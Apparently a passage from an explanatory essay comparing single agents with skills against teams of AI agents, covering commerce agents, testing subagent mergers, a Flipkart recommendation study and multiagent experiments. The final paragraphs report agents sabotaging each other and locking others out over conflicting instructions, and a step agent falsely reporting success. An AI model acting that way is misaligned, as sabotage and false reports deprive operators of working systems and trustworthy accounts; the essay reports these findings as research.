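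Loading a skill takes an extra model call. In *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, written for Anthropic, Shazal and Koen (2026) therefore suggest putting instructions in the main prompt if at least a third of the traffic needs them. Safety and legal rules always belong there. They prefer skills to subagents for online shopping because one conversation may involve a return, the current cart and the catalogue, and every handoff loses some of that information. They still use subagents for self-contained jobs such as deep research, where a subagent reads many documents and returns one short answer. A pharmacy with its own compliance rules may also need a dedicated agent, which should take over the conversation until the task is done.

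A skill replaces a specialist's instructions but not its narrow permissions, so the single agent still has access to the bank tool. Shazal and Koen enforce such limits in code. Their shopping agent can display a cart with a button for placing the order, but its interface has no function for charging the customer. An agent that works for a shop can only propose a price change, which the software applies after someone approves it.

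Their software also checks limits against the result of an action instead of the request. A customer who may buy four tickets and already has three can't get two more by asking again. It applies each session's cart changes one at a time, so two simultaneous requests can't both pass a check against the same old total, as the two €4,800 invoices did earlier.

### What customers found, and how to test a merger

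Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), by Diane Sarkis, extended this advice to large companies. Many let each department build its own agent and then put an orchestrator on top, so the system copies the organisation chart. Anthropic now often recommends merging such subagents into the main agent's loop.

One customer had a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer-facing agent, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent style. Another customer found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its team of agents. Across several companies, a single agent with skills "frequently outperformed" both a team of agents and a single agent with one giant prompt, often at lower cost.

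This experience is useful but hard to weigh, because Anthropic names no customers and gives no quality scores, and the speed figure comes from one company. The quality claim also isn't new evidence, because it refers back to the comparisons in the September guide, where Shazal and Koen had written "consistently" instead of "frequently". According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), shopping carts grew by up to 35% at retailers using Anthropic's shopping agent, but that figure doesn't compare a single agent with a team either.

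The same report points out that Anthropic had spent much of the year promoting teams of agents, with features called Agent Teams and dynamic workflows. The advice for shops concerns work with a lot of shared state, and Anthropic still recommends subagents for verification, parallel work and separate permissions.

The advice changed partly because models have improved. Anthropic argues that models since Claude Opus 4.5 can do much more than most teams expected. The company cut Claude Code's main prompt by over 80% for its newer models, partly by moving material into skills and tools that load on demand. A specialist agent that helped an older model may now only add delay.

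*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, summarises Anthropic's advice for testing each removal of a subagent. A company first collects about ten sample tasks with known correct results. For a baseline, it has the main agent call the existing subagents as tools. It then merges one subagent at a time, beginning with those that wait for each other's results or use the same data. After each merger, it runs every task several times and checks which ones now fail, since a better total score can hide a new failure.

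In Anthropic's example of a support agent, the merged agent was faster, but it answered a question about a delivery date without checking the date, whereas the shipping specialist would have looked it up. In another example, a failure appeared in only one of two runs. A single run has a 50% chance of missing a fault that appears half the time, but the chance that five runs all miss it is about 3%.

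Ten sample tasks are too few for a final decision. If merging subagents breaks 10% of customer requests, ten randomly chosen tasks have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of the broken ones. Shazal and Koen recommend 50 to 100 cases for each type of customer task, and with 50 the chance falls to about 0.5%.

KIberblick notes that the article also advertises Anthropic's own migration tools. But it adds that in early October the testing company Vals AI similarly found that agent teams did hardly any better than single agents and cost much more.

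### A shopping team that beat a fixed pipeline

A system at Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, seems at first to contradict this advice. *Bridging Search and CRM* (Kulkarni, A. and Shah, 2026) describes a team of agents that recommends phones to customers who searched for something like "best smartphones" but clicked on nothing. One agent analyses the search, another looks for suitable phones on the web, a third finds them in Flipkart's catalogue, and a fourth reviews the results. The customer gets the recommendations by WhatsApp.

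The messages have to be short, so the agents follow rules about what to include. If the customer searched for the "latest" phones, the message must give the launch date. If the search mentioned a discount, the message must describe the discount. Otherwise it must leave both out. Kulkarni and colleagues compared an LLM orchestrator that calls the four agents with a fixed pipeline of the same agents, using the same prompts and tools:

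| Design | Recommendations that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| Orchestrated team | 8.5% |
| Fixed pipeline | 35.4% |

The test covered about 2,200 recommendations, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the original request loses detail as each agent in the pipeline rewrites the previous one's output. By the time the last agent works on a message, the word "latest" may be gone. The orchestrator keeps the original request and passes each agent what it needs.

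This is good evidence for keeping the request available throughout the workflow, but not against using a monolithic agent, which the study didn't test. A monolithic agent would also have the customer's words in its context from start to finish. A fixed pipeline might do much better too if every agent received the original search along with the previous output. The orchestrator's freedom to change the route probably explains little of the gap, since it normally calls the agents in the same order as the pipeline for these searches.

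Ordinary code could probably have prevented many of the errors in both designs by checking each message before it went out and sending faulty ones back. It could have used the same simple rules that Kulkarni and colleagues used to count violations, such as whether a search contained "latest" and the message lacked a launch date.

The campaign's click-through rate was about 285% higher than that of earlier WhatsApp campaigns for phones, partly because customers forwarded the messages. But the earlier campaigns didn't use the same agents in a different arrangement, so the comparison doesn't show whether the orchestrator helped.

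### Larger groups of newer agents

Models might get better at working together if they keep improving. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments with groups of agents, mostly without an orchestrator.

In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose their own areas of work. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code:

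| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating group | 266 | 27 million | About 100,000 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | About 310,000 |

About half of the flaws the group found were in places that the independent agents weren't told to search. Counting only the other flaws, the group used roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than using either alone. The agents in the group developed specialities that nobody had assigned, which suggests that a developer doesn't always have to define step agents in advance.

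Flaws in different programs hardly depend on each other. To test more closely connected work, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents did real work on shared files and still had a high acceptance rate.

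Assigning roles to the agents, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, whichever model built them, so better coordination didn't lead to better ones. However, the models' poor taste in games may have hidden the benefits of better coordination.

Another experiment measured the loss of shared context that Cognition warned about. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

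Guessing would have given 50%, so most groups did worse than chance. They relied on what everyone already knew, and they raised private facts too late or gave them too little weight. An orchestrator that receives only a recommendation from each specialist could make the same mistake. Having the specialists return their evidence would be safer, even if that uses more tokens.

Agents also have to judge whether a report is true. Anthropic gave an agent four sources of information about routes without warning it that one was sometimes false. As the false information became more frequent, the share of correct decisions fell to 62% for agents running on Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. An orchestrator that relies on its step agents' reports faces the same problem when one of them reports success for an action that never happened, as in the example of the factory's conveyor belt.

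Copies of one model tend to act alike, which creates problems even when each decision is sensible by itself. In a test with limited capacity for running jobs, agents that had no other way to coordinate kept asking whether their turn had come. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A queue in ordinary code would have prevented these repeated requests.

In the most worrying experiment, three copies of a model received incompatible instructions for the same system, and none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after one locked the others out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. A lock like the one in STRATUS would stop the agents from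 making changes at the same time, but each could still undo the others' work when its turn came. An orchestrator that compared the three instructions before dispatching the agents could halt the work and ask a person which one to follow.
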